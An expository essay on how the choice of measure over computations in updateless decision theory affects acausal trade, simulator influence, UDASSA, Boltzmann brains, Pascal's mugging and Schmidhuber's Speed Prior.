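# How the measure over computations changes acausal trade and the influence of simulators

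## What an updateless agent weighs, and why it needs a measure

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is uncertain about its situation. Most versions start from one agent in one world. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, starts from a decision procedure and every place where that procedure runs. Those places may include exact copies of the agent, a predictor's model of it, and simulations of it in other universes. Since the procedure always gives the same answer to the same input, choosing that answer affects what happens in all of them, and the agent has to add up the effects. To do this, it needs a measure, which is a weighting over computations, with a finite total, that sets how much each one counts. The choice of measure affects, among other things,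 whether agents with no contact could trade favours and whether someone who runs simulations could influence decisions made outside them.

### The updateless rule

The usual example is counterfactual mugging, which the online *Timeline of decision theory* credits to Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. Omega, an honest being who is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

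An agent that updates on what it sees drops the tails world from its calculations. It then sees only a request for $100 with nothing in return, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have willingly committed to paying. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes this inconsistency in both leading theories, causal decision theory (which counts only what an action causes) and evidential decision theory (which treats the action as evidence about the outcome).

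Dai writes the problem as a short program in which the agent begins with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An updateless agent compares these averages and pays, because it keeps its initial weights of one half each even after seeing heads. Paying has the better average here as long as Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

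Paying on heads can matter on tails because Omega must work out what the agent's procedure does with the input "heads" to make its prediction. The procedure therefore runs in the tails world too, as part of Omega's prediction. An instance is any place, in any computation, where the agent's decision procedure runs. Dai pictures the universe as a program that calls this procedure as a subroutine, perhaps many times. Every call with the same input gets the same output, and a differently written subroutine that always returns the same outputs behaves as another instance.

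The rule is easiest to state for policies. A policy is a complete list of responses, one for each input the agent might receive. Write m(P) for the measure of a computation P, and U(P, π) for how good it is, by the agent's lights, that P unfolds as it does when the agent follows policy π. The agent chooses the π with the largest total

V(π) = Σ m(P) × U(P, π),

where the sum runs over all computations P. It then looks up its actual input and gives the response that the chosen policy prescribes.

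Dai's first version picked an output for each input separately. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) presents this version alongside Dai's later correction, which picks the outputs for all inputs at once. McAllister's formulas are more general than the one above because they allow the agent to be unsure how a program will run and to care about combinations of programs. The simple sum gives each world its own weight, which is possible only if the agent values what happens in each computation independently of the rest.

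An updateless agent still uses its evidence, because its observations determine which instances its present choice affects. When cousin_it (2010) explained the theory in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong reader objected that a blackjack player shouldn't think about cards drawn in other universes. cousin_it answered that the player's choice with this hand has no effect on worlds where the player holds a different hand. Those worlds add the same constant to the total whatever the player does now, so they don't affect the comparison. Dai makes a similar point with an urn of five red and five white balls and an agent scored on its predictions. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has been removed, as ordinary updating would. The two approaches differ when something elsewhere depends on what the agent would do here, as Omega's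 payment does.

Updateless choice is not generally accepted, and its foundations are unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, favour it but concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that a fixed algorithm returns a different output from its actual one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study several versions of the theory and ask when an agent would keep its decision procedure over time. *Coherent Care* argues against theories in which agents always update, but allows some updating.

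### Infinitely many worlds, finite weights

The coin example has two worlds, and nobody disputes their weights. Dai suggested a far larger set of worlds as the default. The physicist Max Tegmark hypothesized that every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai thought a general decision theory should allow for this, because we cannot rule it out and because an agent might care about such structures even if they don't exist physically. Even a trivial choice then has infinitely many instances. Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, gives the example of deciding to carry an umbrella, which helps some versions of the person across the multiverse and hurts others.

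Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 1 to each person who meets rain and −0.1 to each person who doesn't, and there are infinitely many people of both kinds. If everyone counts equally, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Adding up the values in groups doesn't solve this, because the answer depends on how we group people, even when every grouping includes everyone. If we group each person who meets rain with one who doesn't, the policy of carrying gains 0.9 per group. If we group each with twenty who don't, it loses 1 per group.

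A finite measure removes this difficulty. Let the total measure be 1, and let r be the share belonging to instances who meet rain. Carrying the umbrella changes the weighted total value by r − 0.1(1 − r), which is positive when r is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. This holds even if there are infinitely many instances on each side. The measure plays the role that the probability of rain plays in everyday decisions. Someone who believes in only one real world also needs such weights, because there are infinitely many hypotheses about what that world is like.

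There are other ways to deal with infinite totals. The simplest scale adds plus and minus infinity to the real numbers, but on that scale no finite improvement changes the value of an infinitely good world. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls this the worst case for anyone who judges acts by their effects. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreals, a richer number system in which infinite sums can have finely graded infinite values, so an improvement can still change the total. But a method that sums a series term by term can be applied to all computations only if they are put in some order, and choosing that order seems much like choosing weights.

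Even when every world has a finite weight, the weighted sum over worlds can diverge. Suppose that all the worlds that take n bits to describe share a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and that together they have 4ⁿ inhabitants, each of whom the umbrella policy affects. The n-bit worlds then contribute about 2ⁿ to the sum, which grows without limit. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved more generally that under weights based on program length, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. This is because the largest number that an n-bit program can produce grows faster with n than any computable function, while the weight only halves with each bit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to the choice between policies, showing that an agent whose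 utility is unbounded, computable and determined by what it perceives cannot use expected utility to rank its policies.

De Blanc suggests that perhaps the simplest fix is to bound the utility function. Matolcsi bounds his in parts, by dividing his concern among several distributions over worlds and moments. A distribution with a weight of 2% can never contribute more than 2% of what he wants, even if space turns out to contain a hundred times as many stars as he thought. Another option is to divide each world's measure among the moments inside it, so that a crowded world gets no extra measure for having more inhabitants. The sum then stays finite as long as no single moment can be worth more than some fixed amount. UDASSA, which weights every moment of experience by the simplicity of its full description, works this way.

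### Description length and pointers

Most proposals for a measure over computations start from the length of programs. A universal computer can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translation. The description length of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the measure of a string of bits as the probability that the universal computer prints it when fed a random program. This is roughly 1/2 raised to the power of the description length, so one extra bit halves the measure and twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

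The total weight of all programs stays finite if the machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A series of coin tosses can then spell out at most one program, so the programs' probabilities add up to at most 1. The Speed Prior, an alternative weighting, also penalizes programs that take longer to run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) identifies the choice of universal computer as the one free parameter in the standard definition. Changing the computer shifts the weights by a factor that is bounded but can be large.

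A short program may generate an enormous universe without specifying any particular person in it. In Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), the shortest program that yields one person's observations consists of the laws of nature and a pointer to that person's location. A pointer locates one observer or moment inside a universe. Picking out one place among a million by number takes about 20 bits, and one among 10²⁴ takes about 80, unless the place has a feature that makes it easy to describe. If the measure covers moments as well as worlds, two instances in the same universe can therefore have very different weights.

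### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate, in which each serves the other's values because it expects the other to reciprocate. The simplest related case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents, which Soares and Fallenstein work through. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner treats the other's move as fixed, sees that it gains 1 more by defecting whatever that move is, and defects. But identical procedures give identical outputs, so either both agents get 2 or both get 1, and an updateless agent cooperates out of self-interest. The agents don't have to be exact copies for this argument to work. If the other agent makes the same move 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

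Now suppose the two agents are in separate universes, and one wants forests while the other wants music. Each can give up 1 unit of what it wants to make 5 units of what the other wants. If they reason about such offers in the same way, a policy of helping means that each gives up 1 unit and gets 5. Neither will ever see whether the other helped, so each must infer it from a model of how the other thinks. They have to rely on that inference in place of the contracts and reputations used in ordinary trade.

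Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on the relative measure of the two universes. Suppose the forest-lover gains 5 units of forest in the other universe for every unit it gives up in its own. If the two universes have equal measure, it comes out ahead by 4 for each unit given up. If its own universe has ten times the measure of the other, it gives up 10 weighted units to gain 5, so it should refuse the trade at that rate.

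### Simulator influence

Simulator influence is a change in an agent's beliefs or choices caused by the possibility that someone is simulating it in order to affect it. Suppose a forecaster must announce red or green. The base-world instance of the forecaster lives in a world that nobody is simulating, where the correct answer is green. A civilisation in another universe runs a thousand copies of the forecaster, shows them the same evidence, and makes red the correct answer for them. None of the 1,001 instances can tell which one it is. A forecaster that treats itself as equally likely to be any of them will say red. The base-world instance will therefore be wrong, which may be what the simulators wanted. They could also influence the forecaster's choices more directly by rewarding the copies that act as they wish.

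Matolcsi thinks that simulated minds like those of present-day humans could easily outnumber real ones. He observes that present-day humans seem to live in the millennium in which a species either spreads to other planets or dies out. Biological minds at that stage use only a tiny part of the usable energy in a universe's history, whereas a mature civilisation might harness a large part of it. He estimates that even a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation devotes a billionth of its resources to simulating minds of this kind would leave the real ones far outnumbered. Any forecast such a mind makes, even about whether it will rain, then depends on what the simulators do.

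### Measure, number of instances and difference made

An updateless agent maximises a sum over worlds, in which the utility of what happens in each world is weighted by that world's measure. The number of instances is not a separate factor in this sum, so being outnumbered does not settle what the agent should do.

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the difference between a world's measure and the number of instances of an agent in it. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The heads world and the tails world each have a measure of one half, but there is one instance of her in the heads world and two in the tails world. Matolcsi has her bet on heads at every waking, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. She breaks even on average, as if heads had a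 probability of 1/3, because she loses her dollar twice in the tails world.

He then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if an independent random draw succeeds, which happens with probability p. Suppose that eating a second piece after forgetting the first adds nothing of value. Choosing heads gives her chocolate with probability 1/2. Choosing the draw gives her at least one piece with probability p in the heads world and 1 − (1 − p)² in the tails world. She is indifferent when p is about 0.382. If two pieces are worth exactly twice as much as one, she is indifferent at 1/3. The coin and the number of wakings are the same in both cases, so the indifference point changes only because the value of a second piece does.

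A world's influence on a decision is its measure multiplied by the difference that the choice makes to its total utility. A world dominates a decision only if that product is large compared with the products for other worlds. Suppose a world with a measure of 0.9 contains a billion simulated instances, whose operators shut the program down immediately after the choice and never look at the result. If nothing of value there depends on the choice, the world contributes zero. A world with a measure of 0.001 and a single instance contributes 10 if the choice there decides something worth 10,000. If each of the billion simulated choices had produced a separate small good, the number of instances would have mattered, because it would have increased the difference that the choice makes. With a measure over moments, the weight of a moment already reflects how hard it is to locate, so an agent that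 also multiplied by the number of instances could count the same thing twice.

Worlds that hold most of an agent's measure may receive little of its influence. Matolcsi illustrates this with his own weights, which he reads as degrees of caring, though he says the figures are more or less made up. He gives only about 0.1% of the total to worlds singled out by their mathematical simplicity. Most of the rest goes to worlds picked out by human concepts, such as how dramatic or how good they are. Yet he estimates that only about 1% of the influence of his decisions is on worlds outside the simple group, because the world around him looks like one governed by simple laws and he has very little idea what he could do from here to help the others.

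## Weighting worlds by simplicity

Unlike Matolcsi's scheme, UDASSA sets the weights by simplicity alone. Its early supporters took those weights to be facts about reality. Wei Dai proposed the view in the late 1990s on the everything-list mailing list. Paul Christiano reinvented it in 2011, according to the wiki entry *UDASSA*. Dai then told him about the earlier version and said he had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory.

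UDASSA has two parts. The first is the universal distribution, which gives every string of bits a measure, and UDASSA treats a moment of experience as such a string. The second is the absolute self-selection assumption, which Finney states in *Summary of UDASSA* as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." An updateless agent can use the first part without the second by weighting moments directly by their measures when it sums utility.

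### The three parts of a description

Written as a formula, the halving rule for a moment x with a description length of L bits is

m(x) ≈ (1/2)ᴸ.

The exact version adds up the weights of all programs that output x, but the shortest one usually contributes most. Finney suspected that for observers like us the main contribution comes from programs that first create a universe and then find the observer inside it. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides the length into three parts:

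L = length of the laws + length of the initial conditions + length of the pointer.

Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fit on about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or about 16,000 bits. The pointer to one person is far shorter. Perhaps 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking the Sun from a list sorted by age takes 75 bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Picking one second of an eighty-year life would add about 31. These figures leave out quantum randomness, which matters a great deal.

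Hutter shows why the pointer has to count by writing the binary numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. The program would be an excellent theory of everything if only the laws and initial conditions counted. But we can't predict anything from it until we know where our universe's record sits. The pointer that gives this position takes about as many bits as the record itself, so the theory is one of the longest once we count the pointer.

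*anthropics in a tegmark multiverse* (Christiano, 2011) applied the weighting directly to experiences. A reader objected that this favours solipsism, because a universe plus a pointer to a mind must be more complex than the mind by itself. Christiano replied that complexity here means the length of the program, however much it computes. Listing even one bit per neuron in the brain would take about 86 billion bits. By Hutter's figures, a program that generates the universe and then finds the brain might take less than 20,000 bits.

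### The case for an objective measure

Hutter derives the rule that the weight halves with every extra bit from an assumption that doesn't favor simplicity. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to, say, 100 bits. A program that stops reading its input after 40 bits does the same thing whatever the remaining bits are, so about 2⁶⁰ programs generate its universe. For a program that stops after 50 bits, the number is about 2⁵⁰. Each extra bit halves the count, so the first universe is 1,024 times as likely as the second. A theorem of algorithmic information theory ensures that the total number of programs generating a universe is not much larger than this count. Hutter concludes that we are most likely in the simplest universe that fits our observations, which is a version of Ockham's razor. His proof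 assumes, for simplicity, that observers see their whole universe, so it covers the laws better than the pointer.

Finney's main argument is that the universal distribution is "dominant". For any other computable distribution, there is a fixed fraction such that the universal distribution gives every string at least that fraction of the weight the other gives it. Someone who adopts the universal distribution can therefore underrate a string only by a limited factor, whichever computable distribution is right. Finney thought it might be the only natural distribution over everything.

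He also liked how it treats copies. He pictures infinitely many universal computers running all possible programs, with a thing's measure being the fraction of them that output it. More copies of a thing give it more measure, even if the copies are exact. Christiano uses this to handle a puzzle about simulated minds. A computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of a brain, and someone splits it into two layers that each keep running the simulation. If we count computers, the split doubles the weight of the experience, though nothing has changed in either layer. With pointers, the thick computer was already easier to find, and Christiano expects each thin one to be enough harder to find that the total weight stays the same. This means a mind on a thick computer counts for more than the same mind on a thin one, which Christiano accepts.

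Finney himself described the distribution's weaknesses in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005). Nobody can compute it exactly. It also gives zero weight to any universe containing a device that solves problems no computer can solve, which seems overconfident. He worried most about the choice of universal computer. One computer may make heads more likely than tails and another the reverse, and both probabilities can't be correct for a real coin. He hoped that one computer would someday emerge as the obvious standard, but knew of no result that picks one out.

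Later defenders have tolerated this problem. In a LessWrong discussion, one compared UDASSA to Newton's theory of gravity, which is wrong but close to the theory that replaced it. This defender expected that in any better theory, measure would still rise smoothly with the number of copies and simpler things would still weigh more, but thought the choice of computer was more likely to be a mistaken question. The other participant doubted that even those two features would last, and complained that UDASSA supplied answers without making the questions any less confusing.

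### Why moments need weights too

Giving each universe a finite weight still leaves the total infinite or undefined if universes grow faster than their weights shrink, or if even one is infinite. UDASSA therefore divides each universe's measure among the moments inside it. In an infinite universe the shares can't be equal, because infinitely many equal shares add up to either zero or infinity.

Places with longer pointers get smaller shares of a universe's measure. For example, a universe might contain an infinite row of planets, numbered from 1. One standard code for whole numbers, in which every codeword marks its own end, uses 2k − 1 bits for a number with k binary digits. If each planet's pointer is its number in this code, planet 1 gets half of the universe's measure, planets 2 and 3 share a quarter, planets 4 to 7 share an eighth, and so on. The shares add up to exactly 1. Planet 1,000,000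 has a 39-bit pointer, so it gets about one part in 550 billion.

This makes the total finite by treating similar people very differently. Planet 1 counts for 275 billion times as much as planet 1,000,000, even if the same people live the same lives on both. The wiki entry *UDASSA* describes this as hard to believe. If pointers start from a natural centre of the universe, a person's measure may change as they walk around a park, though nothing feels more or less real to them.

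The entry also discusses a brain simulation that runs entirely on encrypted data, with the only key hidden in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computation looks like meaningless shuffling. A short program can still extract the mind, but it has to find both the computation and the key. If each takes 100 bits to find, the pointer has 200 bits and the mind's share of the universe's measure falls from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰.

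### Boltzmann brains

Many physicists expect our universe to end in a heat death, in which the stars have burnt out and particles drift at random. Very rarely, these particles will happen to form a Boltzmann brain, a working brain, complete with memories, that soon falls apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* explains that the period with ordinary life is finite, but the later period may be infinite. If so, Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary ones, and someone who counted all brains equally would conclude that they were almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

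Under simplicity weighting, a moment that comes late seems to get almost no weight. A brain of N atoms might take something like 2ᴺ random fluctuations to form by accident. Under the code for planets, all the fluctuations numbered 2ᴺ or higher share only 2⁻ᴺ of the universe's measure, and N is roughly 10²⁶. Matolcsi first presented this as a beautiful solution to the paradox.

A reader named Kaarel then found a shorter pointer. A program can locate the ordinary brain, search the heat-death era for the same pattern and output the first match. The search instructions have a fixed length however long the search takes, and simplicity weighting ignores running time. If these instructions add 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. Numbering the later matches with the same code would divide that millionth among all of them, so even infinitely many matches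 would have only about that much weight in total.

Matolcsi accepted the correction but argued that the paradox is still mostly resolved. A Boltzmann brain falls apart before its choices can achieve anything, so with a millionth of the measure it has almost no influence on which policy is best. Kaarel also worried about universal computers that have the search built into their language, so that a program needs extra instructions to avoid it. On those computers, the Boltzmann brain has more weight than the ordinary one. Further observations would never correct this, because the two brains observe the same things.

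Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* suggests a stranger version of the problem. In any dust cloud, one can choose particles that correspond to the atoms of a brain, and a moment later choose others that correspond to the brain's next state. If a mind is only a series of states, the dust might contain countless minds. A pointer that lists the chosen particles would have at least as many bits as the brain has atoms, so these minds would have negligible weight. But Kaarel's trick also works here if a program can start from the ordinary brain and search the dust for a match.

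### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks for $5 and promises in return to use powers from outside our universe to create 3^^^3 happy people. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posed the problem in *Pascal’s Mugging*, observed that the size of a promise can grow much faster than the length of its description. Writing 3^^^3 takes only five symbols, so a universe in which the stranger is honest might have a weight as large as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Even multiplied by that weight, 3^^^3 lives would outweigh anything else the agent could do with $5.

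If moments have weights too, no stranger can make such an offer. The moments in a universe share its measure, so a universe with a measure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ contributes at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the value of the best possible moment. Matolcsi compares the offer with spending the money on an ice cream. Suppose the ice cream is worth 1, he and similar people in similar situations across all worlds have a measure of 10⁻¹² while eating it, and no moment can be worth more than 1,000. Then paying the stranger can be better only if the worlds in which the stranger is honest have a measure above 10⁻¹⁵, no matter how many people the stranger promises to create.

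This works only if the agent counts lives by their measure. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and counts them one by one, is as vulnerable to Pascal's mugging as before. It also doesn't settle what to do about smaller promises. A stranger who offers to save a thousand people on Earth may be offering a real improvement, so the agent still has to judge how likely he is to be telling the truth.

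Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* considers another remedy, a leverage penalty based on a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson. It divides the prior probability of being able to affect N people by about N, and a separate penalty applies to complexity. The size of the promise then cancels out, and the stranger's importance depends only on how strong his evidence is. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind but sees no better candidate. Pointers produce a very similar penalty, because picking one person out of N by number takes about log₂ N bits, which divides that person's weight by N.

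### Weighting distributions instead of single outputs

Hutter's 111-bit pointer assumed that the laws and initial conditions determine everything that happens. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. A pointer to one moment must then specify the outcomes that led to it, which could take an enormous number of bits. Finney concluded that a many-worlds universe would contribute almost nothing to anybody's measure. He thought one way to avoid this was for quantum randomness to come from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. A small seed, set before the Big Bang, would then have determined every seemingly chance event in the history of life.

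He called this the really weird part, and Matolcsi is suspicious of it too. We have no evidence against it, but it is a lot to conclude about physics from a rule for assigning weights. If a constant of nature looked like an arbitrary number, simplicity weighting in this form would also imply that a short formula for it almost certainly exists, yet Matolcsi wouldn't be surprised if there were none.

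His repair is to give the weights to probability distributions. Let w(D) be 1/2 to the power of the length of the program that describes a distribution D. Each distribution then passes its weight on to outcomes in proportion to their probabilities:

m(x) = Σ w(D) × D(x).

Consider a history containing 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Under the code for planets, all the numbers with 1,000 binary digits together get only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the measure, so it would be astonishing to find oneself in a history that needed one of them as its pointer. But a program for "1,000 fair tosses" might need only 30 bits. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences then gets 2⁻¹⁰³⁰, so together they get 2⁻³⁰, and an ordinary random-looking history is no longer surprising. Matolcsi thinks the early supporters of UDASSA may well have meant this version.

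Hutter has an equivalent rule for comparing theories that involve chance. If a theory gives probability p to what we have observed, he adds log₂(1/p) bits to its length. A simple pattern can still be the better theory under this rule. For example, the binary sequence 11001001000011111101 looks like a record of coin tosses, but it is the beginning of π. Suppose a program for π is 50 bits longer than one for coin tosses. The rule adds one bit to the coin theory for each digit observed, so the coin theory is better for fewer than 50 digits and π is better for more.

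Quantum branches need to be weighted by the Born rule, which makes an outcome's probability the square of the size of its amplitude. Christiano originally hoped that description lengths would explain this rule, and was prepared to tentatively reject his version of the multiverse if they didn't. The repaired version treats the rule, like the laws of physics, as part of a short description that fits our observations. This avoids Christiano's test, but it also means that UDASSA doesn't explain the rule.

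The treatment of Boltzmann brains also changes. A uniform distribution over the first 100 billion years of the universe contains almost no Boltzmann brains, while one over the first 3^^^3 years contains almost nothing else. Both have short programs, so both get considerable weight. But the vast majority of Boltzmann brains experience chaos, so the second distribution gives almost no weight to moments that look like ours. An updateless agent's choice of what to do on seeing an orderly world affects only the instances that see one, and by this comparison nearly all of their measure comes from the first distribution. Kaarel's search program also describes a distribution, concentrated on a single brain, so the factor of a million remains.

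### Raising one's own measure

Agents can make themselves easier to describe. In 2026 Matolcsi based two objections to UDASSA on this, crediting an earlier comment by two people he calls Ryan and Vivek.

The first involves a golden obelisk. If the universe contains 10²⁴ civilisations, picking one by number takes about 80 bits. If humanity builds the biggest obelisk anywhere, a program can find it by searching for the biggest obelisk, which might take only 50 bits. A party held around the obelisk then has about a billion times the measure it would have had without it, so a civilisation that maximises weighted happiness should build one. Every other civilisation has the same reason to build a bigger one. At first the race may do some good, because it shifts measure from lifeless rock to living beings. Soon it only shifts measure from one civilisation to another, and they could end up using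 all their resources on it. Matolcsi admits that obelisks are a joke, and expects that a real race would be over something that is simple to describe but takes a lot of resources to do, such as computing very late digits of π.

His second example comes from a scheme in *Permutation City*. A civilisation designs a world with endless time and resources and writes a program that describes it. People who want to live there add complete copies of their brains to the program. The program is then so long that its weight is negligible, and the civilisation can't run it because its own universe will run out of energy. Instead, it prints the program and pastes copies all over the galaxies. A short program can now simulate the original universe, find the most common piece of text in it and run that text. This gives the ideal world a short description and therefore a substantial measure.

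Matolcsi calls this very silly, but it follows from the rule. Neither trick changes the weight of any program. The program "Simulate this universe and output what happens beside the biggest obelisk" has the same length no matter who builds the obelisk, and the race determines only its output. An updateless agent that accepts the weights must therefore count the obelisk as a real improvement. Weighting distributions doesn't help, because a distribution concentrated on the area around the obelisk also has a short program.

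Civilisations might agree not to race. Most of them could never communicate, so this would have to be an acausal trade, in which each holds back because it expects others who reason similarly to do the same. They could also pool their resources and build one obelisk together. Matolcsi thinks such agreements would help, but he expects some civilisations to defect and a significant share of resources to still go into the race. Restraint makes defection easier, since a small obelisk wins if nobody else has built one. Even a perfect agreement would not remove the odd conclusion that a party matters a billion times more if it is next to an obelisk.

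The alternative is to exclude such tricks by judgement. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi says he expects every formally defined weighting to allow similar tricks, so he makes exceptions that no formula captures. For example, he doesn't care much more about a world because somebody has copied its program across the galaxies. Someone can make such exceptions if their weights express what they care about, but not if they believe the weights measure how real things are, because disliking the consequences of a fact doesn't change it.

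### Doubts about pointers and reality fluid

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what simplicity weighting implies in most cases. He imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten identical people in ten rooms on heads, or ninety people on tails. Prime numbers label the rooms from left to right, the people's hats get bigger from right to left, and pigeons sing on some of the hats. One standard rule favours worlds in proportion to the number of people in the agent's situation, and gives heads a probability of 1/10. Another ignores that number here and gives 1/2. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on whether the shortest pointer uses primes, hats, pigeons or something nobody has thought of. Carlsmith has the same doubt about thick computers, because a pointer that selects atoms may favour them, but one that selects whole computers would not.

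Carlsmith dislikes the results even when the pointers are clear. Suppose someone wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The shortest pointers are the room numbers in binary, and Carlsmith uses a computer on which each extra digit divides the weight by three. Since 2 is written as 10 in binary, Room 1 gets 75% of the weight and Room 2 gets 25%. A bet that pays $30 in Room 1 and costs $70 in Room 2 then has an expected value of $5, yet anyone who accepts it at both wakings always loses $40 overall. An updateless agent that uses these weights would accept the bet, unless it cared about the money left at the end instead of the weighted gains of each waking. The weights are less mysterious if they represent how much the agent cares about each waking, but Carlsmith thinks it is ethically dubious to care more about someone because of a room number.

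He also wonders why he isn't a quark. A program that picks out a particle should be much shorter than one that picks out a human observer, so particles should have more measure. Finney had noticed that his own principle seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3, and answered that we should compare ourselves only with things of similar nature and complexity. The wiki entry *UDASSA* offers a simpler answer for decisions. A utility function can ignore the number 3, even though it may have a very high measure, because nothing good or bad ever happens to it. This doesn't explain why we find ourselves to be people, though.

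Carlsmith is open to the universal distribution as a model of ideal reasoning, and he grants that it handles infinite worlds better than its main rivals. If an infinite world contains infinitely many identical people, well-behaved probabilities must favour some of them over others. But he regards the answers people get from UDASSA as mostly guesswork, and advises against basing important decisions on it.

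Matolcsi's deeper objection is to the idea that some moments exist more than others. People who believe this often call the amount of existence "reality fluid", and he sees no way to learn how it is distributed. If the far side of his room contained much less of it than the near side, he would notice nothing when he walked across.

Finney thought the view predicted that the laws of physics should fit into a fairly short program, that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that there should not be vastly more people in the entire future than are alive today. The first prediction agrees with what physicists have found so far. The second is harder to check. A universe with only a handful of stars would save most of the 75 bits it takes to find the Sun, so it should outweigh ours unless its laws and initial conditions need about that many extra bits,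 and nobody knows whether they do.

All these predictions assume that we are probably in a high-measure moment, which Matolcsi rejects as a basis for decisions. Someone in a low-measure moment may be able to affect high-measure moments later, and would choose badly if they made this assumption. Simulators could also mislead anyone who relied on it, by filling a high-measure universe with people who seem to live in a different one. He adds in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* that simplicity became an attractive starting point only after people had seen physics succeed, so those who adopt it have already used their evidence once. An updateless agent can do without the self-selection assumption, since its sum needs only the weights. But then Finney's predictions no longer follow, and the agent has no observations left to test its weights against.

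## Weighting worlds by how fast they can be computed

Under simplicity weighting, two programs of the same length have the same weight even if one finishes in a second and the other runs for 3^^^3 years. This is why Kaarel's program could search the whole heat-death era for a Boltzmann brain by adding only 20 bits to its length. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a universe less weight the more computation it needs.

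Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe. The programmer's computer may be far more powerful than any that could exist in our universe, but its resources are still finite at any given time, so a sensible programmer would choose the fastest method. The observers inside these universes can't tell how long the program has been running or whether the programmer cares about them. They may be accidental by-products of a search for something else. Schmidhuber thinks they should assume that nobody uses infinite resources, and that a programmer is less likely to run a search the more resources it needs. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the files on a personal computer, most of which took microseconds to generate, while some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days.

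The comparison works only if somebody is using limited computing resources to run our universe. Hutter derived his rule about length from the assumption that all computable universes exist. If they exist without anyone running them, nobody has to save computing resources, and Schmidhuber's argument gives no reason to favour the fast ones.

### Running every program at once

Some ways of running all programs are much slower than others. A program that lists every string in order of length prints a row of n ones only after about 2ⁿ other strings. A better method, which Schmidhuber calls SIMPLE, gives the first program every second step, the second program half of the remaining steps, and so on. It slows each program by a fixed factor, but for the thousandth program that factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

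Schmidhuber's own method, FAST, adapts a search procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin and works in phases. Phase i runs every program whose length L is at most i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ instructions. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 instructions, an 8-bit program gets 4 and a 10-bit program gets 1. Phase 11 restarts all of these programs and gives each one twice as many instructions. Since no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ instructions in total, and repeating the earlier work only about doubles the number of instructions overall.

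An L-bit program that needs t steps finishes in phase L + log₂ t, rounded up, which is the first phase that gives it at least t instructions. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, when FAST has executed up to about two billion instructions, or two million times as many as the program needs by itself. This factor is about the same for every 20-bit program, however long it runs. Schmidhuber concludes that FAST computes each universe as quickly as that universe's own fastest program, apart from a constant factor.

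### The Speed Prior

Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. His Speed Prior for a string x is

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ × Sᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over all phases i, and Sᵢ(x) adds up 2⁻ᴸ for every program whose output in phase i begins with x.

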